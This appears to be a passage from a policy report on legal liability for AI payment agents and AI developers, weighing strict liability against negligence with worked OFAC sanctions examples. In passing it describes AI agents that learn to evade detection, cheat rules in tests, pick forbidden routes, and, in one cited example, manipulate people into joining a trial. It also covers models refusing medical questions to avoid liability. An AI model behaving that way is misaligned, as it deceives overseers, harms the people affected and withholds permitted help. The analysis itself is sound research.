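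Under Arlen and Kraakman's preferred regime, a company that monitored properly but honestly missed a violation would still get the full reduction. It would not get OFAC's disclosure discount, which requires a report. OFAC might still give it credit for its compliance program, but the amount isn't fixed. Arlen and Kraakman warn that credit tied to a result, such as reporting a violation, won't necessarily produce the right amount of monitoring.

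### When another bank reports the same payment

A company that finds and discloses its own violation can still lose the disclosure discount, because OFAC denies it when another bank has blocked and reported a payment in the same series.

This was one of the main disputes over the 2009 guidelines. Eight of the 11 sets of comments discussed the definition of voluntary self-disclosure, and many of those objected to the exclusion. Banks said it affected them disproportionately. A trade group said it defined "the entire import-export sector out of" the discount, and the securities industry said most of its firms' reports wouldn't qualify. OFAC replied that each industry's claim to be singled out was less convincing because so many industries made it. This answers the charge of unfairness to banks, but a rule that treats every industry alike can still discourage companies from looking for their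 own violations.

OFAC also argued, more convincingly, that once it knows of a transaction, it can subpoena further details, so it doesn't need to offer a discount for them. And it intended its reduction for substantial cooperation to give companies reported by others "much (but not all)" of the benefit of disclosure. Some commenters complained that losing the discount harmed a company's reputation, and OFAC agreed to mention substantial cooperation publicly where appropriate.

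The effect on monitoring can be large. Suppose the 20% of violations that the authority finds without monitoring all come from other banks' reports. If the company monitors, those 20% still cost it the full fine of 100, and only the other 60% that come to light cost 25. Its expected fine is

6% × (20% × 100 + 60% × 25) = 2.1

This is slightly more than the 2 it expects to pay without monitoring, so the exclusion removes its financial reason to monitor. The cooperation credit doesn't restore that reason, because a company that never monitored can also cooperate once OFAC contacts it. With the top cooperation reduction of 40% for violations reported by others, the company expects to pay 1.62 if it monitors and 1.2 if it doesn't.

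Kaplow and Shavell's model nevertheless gives OFAC some support. OFAC gains little by giving a discount for information it is about to receive anyway. And if other banks catch many of a company's violations, ignoring them becomes expensive. If they reported half, the company would expect to pay 5 without monitoring and 3.45 with it, even under OFAC's exclusion. The exclusion does the most harm when other banks catch too few violations to make ignoring them expensive, but enough to make the discount unreliable.

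The rule is harder to defend for a series of payments. OFAC may learn from one blocked payment that something is wrong, but not that there were 99 others. Only the company may know about those, and in Kaplow and Shavell's model it would receive a reward for reporting them. OFAC answers that it can subpoena the records and give credit for cooperation. That works if OFAC recognizes the single report as a sign of a wider problem and the company has searched its records well enough to respond fully.

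AI agents make a deployer more likely to lose the discount because they can repeat a violation quickly. Suppose each forbidden payment has an independent 1% chance of being blocked and reported by another bank. The chance that at least one has been reported is about 10% after ten payments, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000. A deployer that wants the discount therefore has to find the problem within the first few payments.

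### Logs, and violations by the thousand

An agent's log can help the deployer prevent violations, but it is also evidence against the deployer. The threat of losing a job can't deter an AI agent, so its log prevents violations only if a person or a program reads it and stops the agent. An unread log is the worst case in Arlen's argument because it adds evidence without reducing violations. An agent penalized only for detected violations may also learn to avoid detection.

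A log is far more useful to the deployer if software checks it continually. Suppose the payment agent would send 1,000 forbidden payments of $5,000 before the route closed, and the authorities would have a 20% chance of discovering them. If the case is not egregious, with a penalty of $10,000 per payment, the expected penalty is 20% × 1,000 × $10,000, or $2 million. Now suppose the software stops the agent after 20 payments. Even if all 20 are discovered and OFAC gives no discount, the penalty is $200,000. The check prevents 98% of the violations, so pure strict liability is enough to make it worthwhile, and Arlen's objection doesn't apply.

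It applies fully to a deployer that starts looking too late. Suppose all 1,000 payments have gone out, the route has closed and no other bank has noticed. Searching the old logs can't prevent anything. The deployer pays $2.5 million if it searches and discloses what it finds, but expects to pay $2 million if it doesn't search. Bank of America searched narrowly before OFAC sent its subpoena, as one would expect from a company with this incentive, though poor organization could explain the narrow search equally well.

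OFAC could change the deployer's decision by reducing the penalty for each disclosed payment to $2,000 or raising the penalty for each undisclosed one to $12,500. But it already has a stronger threat, which is to find the case egregious. It might do so because a deployer that deliberately ignored its logs had reason to know of the payments, and the base penalty would then rise to $377.7 million. If the deployer thinks there is even a 1% chance of that finding once OFAC discovers the payments, the expected cost of not disclosing rises from $2 million to about $2.7 million, and disclosing becomes the cheaper option.

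It is unclear how seriously deployers take this threat, since OFAC criticized Bank of America's investigation in the bank's 2026 case but did not find the case egregious. Whistleblowers may be a more immediate worry. Any engineer who can read the log can report a violation, and the deployer gets no disclosure credit for a report that its senior management didn't authorize. One commenter wanted OFAC to make whistleblowers notify senior management first, but OFAC refused. The more people who can read the log, the riskier it is for the deployer to assume that nobody will report a violation.

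Frequent checks also make disclosure cheaper. A deployer that finds the problem after 20 payments can disclose it for $50,000, but waiting until there are 1,000 would raise the cost to $2.5 million.

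## When does strict liability deter too little or too much?

Strict liability gives a company the right incentive to limit its AI agents only if the company expects to pay about what their harm costs. It expects to pay less if the authorities miss most violations, or if it would go bankrupt before paying in full. If it expects to pay more, it may give up work that is worth doing.

### Violations nobody finds

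If the authorities find only a share q of violations, they have to charge more for each one they find:

penalty = harm ÷ q

Suppose each violation does 100 of harm and the authorities find 20% of them. The penalty has to be 500 so that a company expects to pay 20% × 500 = 100 for each violation.

The bank in the payment example could spend $200,000 a year on screening to remove a 10% chance of $5 million in harm. If OFAC catches one violation in five, screening saves the bank money only if the penalty is more than $10 million. The expected penalty for a violation equals the harm only if the penalty is $25 million.

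OFAC took 14 public enforcement actions in 2025. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* counts 11 settlements and three penalty notices, worth more than $265 million in total. One case, against the venture capital firm GVA Capital, accounted for about 81% of that, and the other 13 averaged about $4 million. OFAC had taken another five actions by mid-August 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *US Economic Sanctions* (2026). q can't be calculated from these counts because nobody knows how many violations go unnoticed.

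The penalties look low for a system that misses many violations. Apple, Amazon and Bank of America paid between 41% and 79% of the value of their transactions. Some companies pay more. JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* describes Fracht, a freight forwarder that paid $995,000 to charter an aircraft OFAC had blocked for its links to an Iranian airline. Fracht settled for $1,610,775, about 1.6 times the charter price. If the harm equaled the transaction value and OFAC found one violation in five, the right penalty for Fracht would have been about $5 million.

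But transaction value is a poor measure of harm. A blocked bank that passes on a $5,000 payment may earn only a small fee, while a blocked arms dealer could do far more than $5,000 of harm with the same money. So the low ratios don't prove that OFAC's penalties are too small.

The statutory maximum, which is the greater of $377,700 and twice the transaction's value, limits how heavily OFAC could penalize large payments in any case. If the harm equals the value and OFAC finds 20% of violations (q = 20%), the penalty has to be five times the value, which is more than the law allows for any payment above $75,540. But for a $5,000 payment, OFAC could charge $377,700, which would be enough even if it found only one violation in 75.

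It is much easier to deter a bank from using a route it knows is forbidden than to get it to spend enough on preventing violations it doesn't know about. If the route saves $10 on a $5,000 payment and the ordinary penalty is $10,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of getting caught cancels the gain. But deployers rarely face that choice. They decide how much to spend on prevention, and the violations that enforcers miss matter a great deal to that decision.

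### Companies that can't pay

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who never reach court from those who do but can't pay. Raising penalties helps with the first group but can leave more injurers unable to pay. The $25 million penalty in the example might deter a large bank, but a small payments company couldn't pay it.

A company that can't pay for all the harm it may cause is "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that such a company treats its assets as the most it can lose. A company with $30,000 in assets therefore treats a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one.

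Strict liability deters too little when a deployer can't pay for all the harm its agent might do. Suppose an agent has a 1% yearly chance of doing $10 million of harm, and a precaution that costs $50,000 a year would reduce the chance to 0.2%. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents 0.8% × $10 million = $80,000 of expected harm a year. But if the deployer has only $5.5 million, it can't pay more than that in damages, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only 0.8% × $5.5 million = $44,000, which is less than the precaution costs.

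Under strict liability, the precaution saves the deployer 0.8% × $5.5 million, or $44,000. That is less than its $50,000 cost, so the deployer skips it. Under negligence, taking the precaution ends the deployer's liability, including liability for the remaining 0.2% chance. It therefore saves 1% × $5.5 million, or $55,000, and the deployer takes it.

| Deployer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Who buys the $50,000 precaution? |
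|---|---|---|---|
| $4.5 million | $36,000 | $45,000 | Nobody |
| $5.5 million | $44,000 | $55,000 | Only a deployer facing negligence |
| $7 million | $56,000 | $70,000 | Both |
| $10 million or more | $80,000 | $100,000 | Both |

So negligence does better here, but only for companies with between $5 million and $6.25 million. The range is wider when the precaution leaves more of the risk. If it reduced the chance only to 0.4%, strict liability would work only for companies with more than about $8.3 million, while negligence would still work for those with more than $5 million. This complicates the case for strict liability, because its main advantage, limiting how much companies do, is also largest when a lot of harm remains.

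The comparison assumes that claimants can always prove carelessness. If they sometimes fail, a company without the precaution faces less expected liability under negligence. The $5.5 million deployer would buy the precaution only if it expected to lose at least 91% of the cases in which it had been careless. Claimants are unlikely to win that often when the deployer holds the logs they need as evidence.

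A mixed regime can have much the same effect as negligence here. Suppose a careful deployer pays a reduced penalty of $1 million while a careless one pays the full $10 million. The precaution then cuts the deployer's expected penalty from $55,000 to $2,000, saving $53,000, so the deployer buys it. The deployer would buy it only if the reduced penalty were below $2.5 million. With a discount that large, careful deployers pay for little of the harm their agents still do.

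Shavell's model assumes that precautions don't use up the company's money. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that if they do, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. One possible reason is that a company would lose the money anyway if it were ruined, so spending it on precautions costs slightly less than it seems. In the example, this saving is only $100, because the deployer that takes the precaution has a 0.2% chance of ruin. It would matter more for a company likely to fail.

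### Insurance and minimum assets

An obvious remedy is to require deployers to buy liability insurance, since few judgment-proof companies would buy enough voluntarily. If the deployer with $5.5 million doesn't take the precaution, full coverage at a fair price costs $100,000 a year, and 45% of that pays for losses the deployer would never bear itself.

If the law requires full coverage and the insurer can check whether the deployer has taken the precaution, taking it lowers the premium from $100,000 to $20,000. The deployer then spends $50,000 on the precaution to save $80,000. The $20,000 premium also makes the deployer pay for the remaining harm, so it won't run the agent unless the work is worth that much.

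The remedy backfires if the insurer can't see what the deployer does. The deployer then pays the same premium with or without the precaution, so it skips the precaution and saves the $50,000. This is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured company at least risks its own assets. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

Shavell thought insurers could verify safety devices cheaply but would have more trouble verifying behavior, such as how well an electric utility trains its operators. By that reasoning, an insurer could check that payment software rejects blocked names or that an AI agent can't spend more than a set sum, but would find it harder to learn whether employees read the payments they approve. An insurer could also charge by the number of payments, as some car insurers charge by the mile. That would help limit how many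 payments the agent makes, which courts rarely examine under negligence.

Insurers still need to estimate how often agents cause harm, and they have little claims history to use. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the availability and scope of insurance should inform which liability is reasonable to impose. They would use different rules for different applications. Insurance is also a doubtful remedy for sanctions penalties, because a contract covering conduct that violates public policy may be void.

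Another remedy, though a crude one, is to let only companies with enough assets run risky agents. A $10 million minimum would exclude the deployer with $5.5 million in assets, even if its agent earned far more than the $70,000 combined cost of the precaution and the remaining harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both kinds of requirement can exclude companies that ought to take part.

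The state could also order deployers to take the precaution. That works regardless of a company's wealth, if the regulator knows which precautions are worth taking. But, as under negligence, a deployer that complies may still run its agent too much.

### Disasters too large to insure

Insurance requirements cannot cover harm that exceeds what insurers can pay. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes making companies pay for such risks before the disaster happens. Courts would hold AI developers strictly liable, and would add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked an uninsurable disaster.

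In Weil's example, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer serious side effects. Ordinary damages would pay for their injuries. Weil would also make the company pay for the larger risk that the accident revealed, which is that a more capable system might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

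Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, and a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, charging $1 billion per accident covers the whole risk. If there are only ten, each charge would have to be $100 billion, which is more than the company and its insurers could pay. Weil accepts this limit and would consider requiring government approval, as for new drugs, if warnings turned out to be rare.

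The approach also depends on courts estimating the chance and size of a disaster that hasn't happened. Punitive damages would make companies especially keen to hide accidents that warn of such a disaster, which the public most needs to hear about. A large discount on damages for reporting these accidents, like OFAC's discount on penalties, would be a sensible addition.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for harm too large for any "victim, deployer, or insurer" to absorb. Such harm may also be too large for the developer to absorb.

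Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence works better in such cases. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose one of three safety programs. The next table shows what each one costs, in millions of dollars. The last column assumes that a court would accept the advanced program as due care.

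| Safety program | Its cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | **60** | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | **50** |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | **400** | 205 | 200 |

Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic program, while negligence leads it to choose the advanced one. On these numbers, it would never adopt the comprehensive program, which is by far the best for society, although Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive programs. If the court required the comprehensive program, the developer would choose the basic one and accept being negligent, because that would cost it $60 million instead of $200 million. The court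 would therefore get a safer result by requiring only the advanced program. For the developer to adopt the comprehensive program, it would need more than $30 billion in assets under negligence, if the court required that program, and more than $37.5 billion under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following best practices might save the company from bankruptcy, but can't make that argument under strict liability. The lawyer can make it under OFAC's rules, though, because OFAC gives credit for compliance.

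### Banks that turn lawful customers away

The usual example of too much deterrence in finance is "de-risking". According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Treasury uses this word for wholesale decisions to avoid broad categories of customers rather than assess and manage the risk of each one. At Congress's direction, the Treasury produced a strategy on the problem in April 2023. Rosenberg (2023), in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, called it the first such strategy the United States had released.

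Money-transfer companies and charities that work in dangerous countries are among the customers most affected. In 2012, during a famine in Somalia that killed more than 250,000 people, US banks closed the accounts of Somali-American companies that sent money there. According to Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking*, the banks said they couldn't manage the risk because terrorist groups under US sanctions operated in the country and its financial sector was poorly governed.

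For a 2018 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, interviewed 12 money-transfer companies serving Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 said that they or their agents had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2021), which describes those interviews, also cites a 2017 survey of US charities working abroad, in which two thirds reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers (37%) and higher fees (33%) were much more common than closed accounts (6%).

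Some of these organizations then moved cash themselves. Money-transfer companies flew suitcases of cash to Dubai, declared it at customs and sent it on to Somalia. Employees of one charity carried €500,000 into Syria hidden in their clothes. This is dangerous for the couriers. It also makes the money hard for the authorities to trace, so de-risking can defeat one purpose of the rules that encourage it.

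### How much of this does strict liability cause?

Strict liability is only one of several reasons for a bank to drop a customer. Suppose a money-transfer company would bring a bank $20,000 a year in fees, but checking its transfers for money laundering and sanctions violations would cost $18,000. Even with those checks, the bank would have a 2% chance of violating sanctions.

| Situation | Cost of checks | Expected sanctions penalty | Bank's profit |
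|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $18,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Strict liability, $50,000 penalty | $18,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Strict liability, $377,700 penalty | $18,000 | $7,554 | –$5,554 |
| Negligence, more expensive money-laundering checks | $21,000 | $0 | –$1,000 |

The bank drops the customer in the last two rows, in one because of a very large penalty for a violation that careful checks missed, and in the other because of the cost of the checks, which has nothing to do with strict liability. Under strict liability with a moderate penalty, the bank makes less profit but keeps the customer. If a violation does $50,000 of harm, the bank ought to consider the $1,000 as a cost too.

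Most of the evidence suggests that banks refuse risky customers because of money-laundering rules and the cost of checks. Bank representatives told GAO that they refused customers largely because of those rules, and that the staff time needed to check a risky customer often cost more than the account earned. Treasury staff called profitability the primary cause. Sanctions came up as a further factor. Sue Eckert, a researcher who testified to Congress in 2018, listed liability risk and penalties among many causes, along with reputation and business strategy (Eckert, 2018).

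Banks near the Mexican border dropped accounts over money-laundering concerns, and GAO recommended a review of the money-laundering rules in response, according to Reg Report (2018). Sanctions appear to have played little part there, so de-risking can happen without them. In Venezuela, where sanctions were the main issue, some banks refused all dealings with the country even though the Treasury had issued licenses allowing humanitarian transfers, Devex reports. A licensed transfer is lawful, so strict liability for unlawful ones can't be the whole explanation. The banks may have feared that they would misread the license or that some of the money would end up with a blocked person.

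The money-laundering rules are also closer to negligence than to strict liability. They require banks to verify customers, keep records, report suspicious transactions and run a compliance program, so a bank doesn't break them merely because a customer launders money. But banks told GAO they weren't sure how much checking regulators expected. They also said some examiners wanted them to investigate their customers' own customers, which official guidance doesn't require. Craswell and Calfee's theory of uncertain standards would predict that banks become overcautious. A post on LexBlog criticizes the Treasury's strategy for not fully counting this uncertainty as a root cause.

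So replacing strict liability with negligence in sanctions law might not bring these customers back, because banks would have another uncertain standard to worry about. Large penalties are probably the more serious problem. According to Thomson Reuters, banks told the Treasury that they tend to avoid customers who could expose them to tougher action by regulators or law enforcement. A bank may fear that action under either standard.

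None of this evidence measures the effect of strict liability by itself. GAO held five discussion groups, each with two to five organizations that weren't chosen at random. Banks may also prefer to blame regulators for decisions they made to save money. A better study would compare similar banks' account closures before and after a change in the liability standard alone.

AI agents could reduce de-risking or increase it. GAO's sources said that staff were the largest cost of checking these customers, so an agent that did the checks reliably might make many of these customers profitable again. But a deployer that fears its payment agent will cause a violation could tell it to refuse every transfer to a list of countries. That takes one line of instructions, and long-standing customers can't complain to the agent as they would to a branch manager.

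### Benefits that a company can't charge for

Families in Somalia gain far more from a transfer than a bank earns in fees. AI developers also capture only part of the benefit they create, and Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that a developer that must also pay for all the harm its model does will develop too little AI.

Suppose a medical chatbot feature would earn a developer $60 and give other people another $50 in benefits that the developer can't charge for. Even with due care, the feature would cause $80 of harm. Its total benefits of $110 exceed that harm, so the feature is worth having. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm and lose $20 by offering the feature, so it wouldn't. Under negligence, a developer that takes due care isn't liable for the harm, so it would offer the feature and keep the $60.

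Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be especially large for general-purpose models, which people use in ways their developers can't foresee. In one of the article's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft might make its model a worse teacher for everyone. In another example, a strictly liable developer might have its model refuse to give advice about safe doses of a common medicine. The article also suggests that liability has probably driven some useful vaccines from the market.

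Weil has replied that governments should subsidize AI work that benefits other people, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and use liability to address the harm. Shavell took the same view in his 2018 article. In the example, a $50 subsidy would turn the developer's $20 loss into a $30 gain, equal to society's gain.

But Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't help. A developer with a large government grant would still lose money on each medical answer that led to a claim, so it would keep the grant and have the model refuse medical questions. The subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which would take a great deal of expertise to administer. Ramakrishnan doesn't expect legislatures to create such a subsidy soon, and argues that until they do, courts shouldn't impose strict liability on activities that benefit outsiders.

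This is a strong objection to Weil's remedy, but it also applies to negligence. Excusing a careful developer from paying for $80 of harm works like an $80 subsidy. The subsidy depends on the harm, not on the benefit to others, so the most harmful features get the largest subsidies. If the chatbot feature gave outsiders only $10 of benefits, it would leave society $10 worse off, but the developer would still offer it under negligence.

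Ramakrishnan answers that courts can adjust negligence, for instance by ruling that a developer has no duty of care where liability would harm useful work too much. Courts would then have to estimate benefits to the public, which is also difficult, but they could at least do it case by case.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil also argues that liability wouldn't slow innovation much if AI is as valuable as developers expect, because they and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm. Liability would slow them down only when the expected harm started to rival the benefits, and at that point the public should want them to slow down. This argument is sound if prices reflect most of the benefits. Ramakrishnan argues that they don't, so the dispute depends on how much of the benefit prices reflect. Nobody has measured that well, and either side could be right about a particular use of AI.

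Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law covers the decision to release a dangerous model. Weil thinks courts will ask only whether the developer took the available precautions. Ramakrishnan points to drug cases in which selling a product at all could be negligent, and reports finding no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous misbehavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan is probably right about extreme cases, such as the release of a model that its developer knows to be dangerous. But negligence liability in those cases would do little to limit how many payments a reasonably safe agent makes.

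### From developers to deployers

Much of Ramakrishnan's argument is weaker when the defendant is a deployer. A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, but a bank chooses its agent's task. The bank also collects more of the benefit. If an agent makes transfers faster and cheaper, the bank saves money and can charge customers for the better service. Competition may pass some of the gain on to customers, but they still pay for what they get, so a price that included the remaining harm would discourage only transfers that weren't worth making.

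Some deployers create large benefits for outsiders. A hospital whose agent detects an outbreak early protects people who will never be its patients. The first companies to use a new kind of agent also teach others what can go wrong. Strict liability could discourage deployers like these from doing valuable work, as Ramakrishnan fears.

Weil's reply is more practical here too, because a government can identify a deployer's useful work more easily than a developer's. OFAC already singles out some transactions by issuing licenses for humanitarian transfers. A license removes the penalty for a lawful transfer but doesn't cover the cost of the checks, which may be why some banks still refused to deal with Venezuela.

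Two of the proposals that GAO discussed come closer to a subsidy. One is a central source of information about customers, so that banks wouldn't each have to investigate the same charity separately. Banks and officials pointed out that shared records wouldn't solve the problem in places where nobody can reliably establish who receives the money. The other proposal is for a US agency to receive emergency aid money in a dangerous country and distribute it, so that banks wouldn't have to handle the riskiest step. Treasury staff worried that this could reduce such countries' motivation to reform their own governments.

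## Who should pay, the developer of the model or the company that deployed it?

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about strict liability for developers. In the payment example, OFAC would penalize the bank, which made the forbidden payments but didn't build the model. But a better-trained model might never have chosen the blocked bank. For such cases, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

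Suppose forbidden routes do $50,000 of harm a year at each bank that uses a model. Each bank could prevent four fifths of that harm with screening that costs $20,000 a year. The developer could prevent the same share at every bank by spending $3 million a year on better training. If 20 banks use the model, screening costs them $400,000 a year in total, so the banks are the cheapest avoiders. With 1,000 banks, the total rises to $20 million, well above the developer's $3 million, so the developer is the cheapest avoider.

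A court would rarely have figures this neat. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff therefore asked instead who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. A court using this test has to identify the party that should look for the right precaution, but doesn't have to find the precaution itself.

### The payment agent's limits, one at a time

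| Precaution | Cheapest avoider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal, and how hard to push for it | Deployer | The bank writes the instructions |
| Permissions | Deployer | Only the bank knows which accounts the agent needs |
| Hard prohibitions | Deployer | The block has to be in the bank's own payment software |
| Spending caps and human approval | Deployer | The bank knows what its normal payments look like |
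| Testing | Both | The developer can test general behavior once for everyone, but only the bank can test the agent with its own tools and routes |
| Logging | Both | The developer can make the model's steps visible, and the bank holds the payment records |
| Reducing the model's tendency to break rules | Developer | That tendency comes largely from training |
| Not deploying | Deployer | The bank knows whether simpler software would do |

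Most of the limits would cost the deployer less to impose than the developer, but the developer builds the model, which greatly affects how often an agent cheats. In Gray Swan's tests, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% depending on the model. Still, even a developer with an excellent model can't stop a bank from giving the agent access to every account.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, thinks developers should bear more of the liability. In support of a model bill on product liability, it argues that developers have exclusive control over design, training data and safety mechanisms, while deployers have little ability to test or fix a model. This fairly describes a small business that buys a finished agent. It fits a bank much less well, because the bank can test its agent and use software to block a route whatever the model tries to do.

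Calabresi's test works best when one party can prevent the harm alone. Here both the developer and the bank should take precautions, and splitting liability between them doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the law always made the bank pay 60% of the harm and the developer 40%. A precaution that costs the bank $40,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm would save the bank only $30,000, so the bank wouldn't take it.

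### When a contract can move the cost

The party that the law makes liable doesn't have to be the one that pays. Suppose the law holds each of the 1,000 banks liable. Better training costs $3,000 per bank and would replace $20,000 of screening. The developer could raise its price by $5,000 per bank and promise to reimburse any bank whose agent breaks the rules because of the model. That promise would give the developer a reason to improve the model, much as if the law had made it liable. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally in 1960 that if bargaining is easy, the parties will settle on the same precautions whichever of them is liable.

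Contracts can shift liability to either the developer or the deployer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) cites Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers against copyright suits over its AI's output, and suggests that such a promise can commit a developer to preventing infringement. But the Future of Life Institute reports that developers of the most advanced models use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. A startup with no bargaining power may have to accept those terms even if the developer could prevent the harm far more cheaply.

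A promise to reimburse is also hard to enforce if the companies disagree about the cause. If the payment agent chose a blocked bank after the deployer had told it to cut costs at all times, the developer would blame the instructions and the deployer would blame the model. The developer might also go bankrupt and be unable to pay.

The law sometimes limits how companies can shift liability by contract. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company can't use a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person, but companies can still largely settle among themselves who bears the cost. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm goes further and would void any clause that makes another company reimburse the developer.

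Sanctions penalties are a special case because the bank may be unable to pass them on to the developer. OFAC will collect from the bank regardless of its contract with the developer. The developer could promise to reimburse the bank, but courts might refuse to enforce that promise for the same reason they might refuse to enforce insurance against the penalty. If so, the bank could still negotiate for better testing or a lower price, but it would keep the risk of paying the penalty.

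### Who should be liable when contracts don't settle it?

In a paper first published in 2025, De Chiara, Manna and Singh built a mathematical model of the case in which contracts can't reallocate liability. An expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm someone else. An AI system recommends one of them, but it may be hallucinating, which means producing plausible output that has no sound basis. The paper calls the expert the AI's operator, which corresponds to the deployer in this report.

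The model makes these main assumptions:

- The developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable, but the operator can't see whether it has. The operator knows only how reliable the technology is in general.
- If the AI is reliable, its recommendation is correct. If it is hallucinating, its recommendation is random and so is right half the time. With reliability p, the AI is right with probability p + (1 − p)/2.
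- The operator can pay to check a recommendation before acting on it. A check catches some hallucinations but not all.
- If the risky option causes harm, the operator's reputation suffers even when the developer pays the damages.
- Both parties have enough money to pay for the harm.

If the operator is liable, it checks whenever checking is worth the cost to society, because it bears all the harm. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because buyers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see and the developer doesn't pay for the harm. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but the operator has less reason to be careful.

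The paper illustrates this with an example in which the risky option earns the operator 4 but has a 30% chance of causing 20 in harm and a further 4 in damage to the operator's reputation. Without AI, the risky option has an expected value of 4 − 30% × 24 = −3.2. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The following table applies the paper's formulas to this example. Gains are the two parties' combined earnings after paying for harm, checks and investment.

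| General reliability of the technology | Operator liable: does it check? | Operator liable: joint gain | Developer liable: reliability after investment | Developer liable: joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | **0.50** | 48% | 0.23 |
| 50% | Yes | **1.12** | 63% | 0.99 |
| 70% | Yes | 1.74 | 80% | **1.78** |
| 90% | No | 2.36 | 98% | **2.60** |

In this example, the operator has too little reputation at stake to do any checks when the developer is liable. At 30% and 50% reliability, the operator's checks are worth more than the developer's investment, so it is better to hold the operator liable. Developer liability becomes the better rule at a reliability of about 65%. At 90%, the operator doesn't check under either rule, so holding it liable achieves nothing, while holding the developer liable still leads to a better product.

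This illustrates the paper's main result, which is that operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads the operator to check, and that developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough. The best rule for an AI system in 2026 might therefore be wrong a few years later.

Improvements can also backfire. If operators get better at catching hallucinations, the developer may invest less because it expects their checks to save it from paying. If the underlying technology improves, operators may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Developer liability can also make an operator too cautious. For example, a surgeon with a lot of reputation to lose may avoid a mediocre AI system because they know they won't bother to check it.

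One compromise is to hold the operator liable unless it checked the agent's work, in which case the developer pays. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to too many checks, some done only to shift liability. For example, a bank could have an employee click "approve" on every payment without reading it. A court would need evidence of what the employee actually checked, which could be expensive to obtain.

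How well the model fits the payment agent depends mostly on its assumption that buyers can't see how reliable an AI system is. If they can, operator liability leads both sides to the best decisions in the paper's model, because the developer can charge for an improvement that saves the operator money. Public tests such as Gray Swan's make reliability easier for buyers to see, and a bank that has to pay for violations has a good reason to pay more for an agent that rarely commits them. Better public testing therefore strengthens the case for making deployers pay, though tests on general tasks reveal only part of what a bank needs to know.

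Errors in the model are also random, whereas a misoptimizing agent picks the forbidden route because it is cheap. Such an agent could handle almost every ordinary payment correctly and still use a blocked bank whenever it offers a lower price. Checking cheap new routes would therefore be useful even when the agent looked very reliable overall, so the deployer should probably stay liable for longer than the table suggests.

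Finally, the model gives each operator only one decision, so it leaves out how many payments the agent handles. If the developer paid for all the harm and charged a flat subscription, the bank would have no financial reason to limit its agent's workload. A fee per payment that covered the expected harm would give it one. But if the developer charged every bank the same fee, a bank that gave its agent reckless permissions would pay no more than a careful one.

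### Who pays under current law and proposals

Lawmakers have mostly put strict liability for AI on developers. The most important such law is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

The manufacturer is liable even if it was careful, but the injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can presume either point if it is likely to be true but the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove it. The manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defense. The defense could matter a great deal for AI agents,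 which often surprise their developers.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use only for work. They can't claim for purely financial losses. So if the payment agent's route made a company lose a valuable order, the company couldn't use the directive against anyone. The bank wouldn't normally be liable under the directive for merely using the model, but it could count as a manufacturer if it built the agent or substantially modified it.

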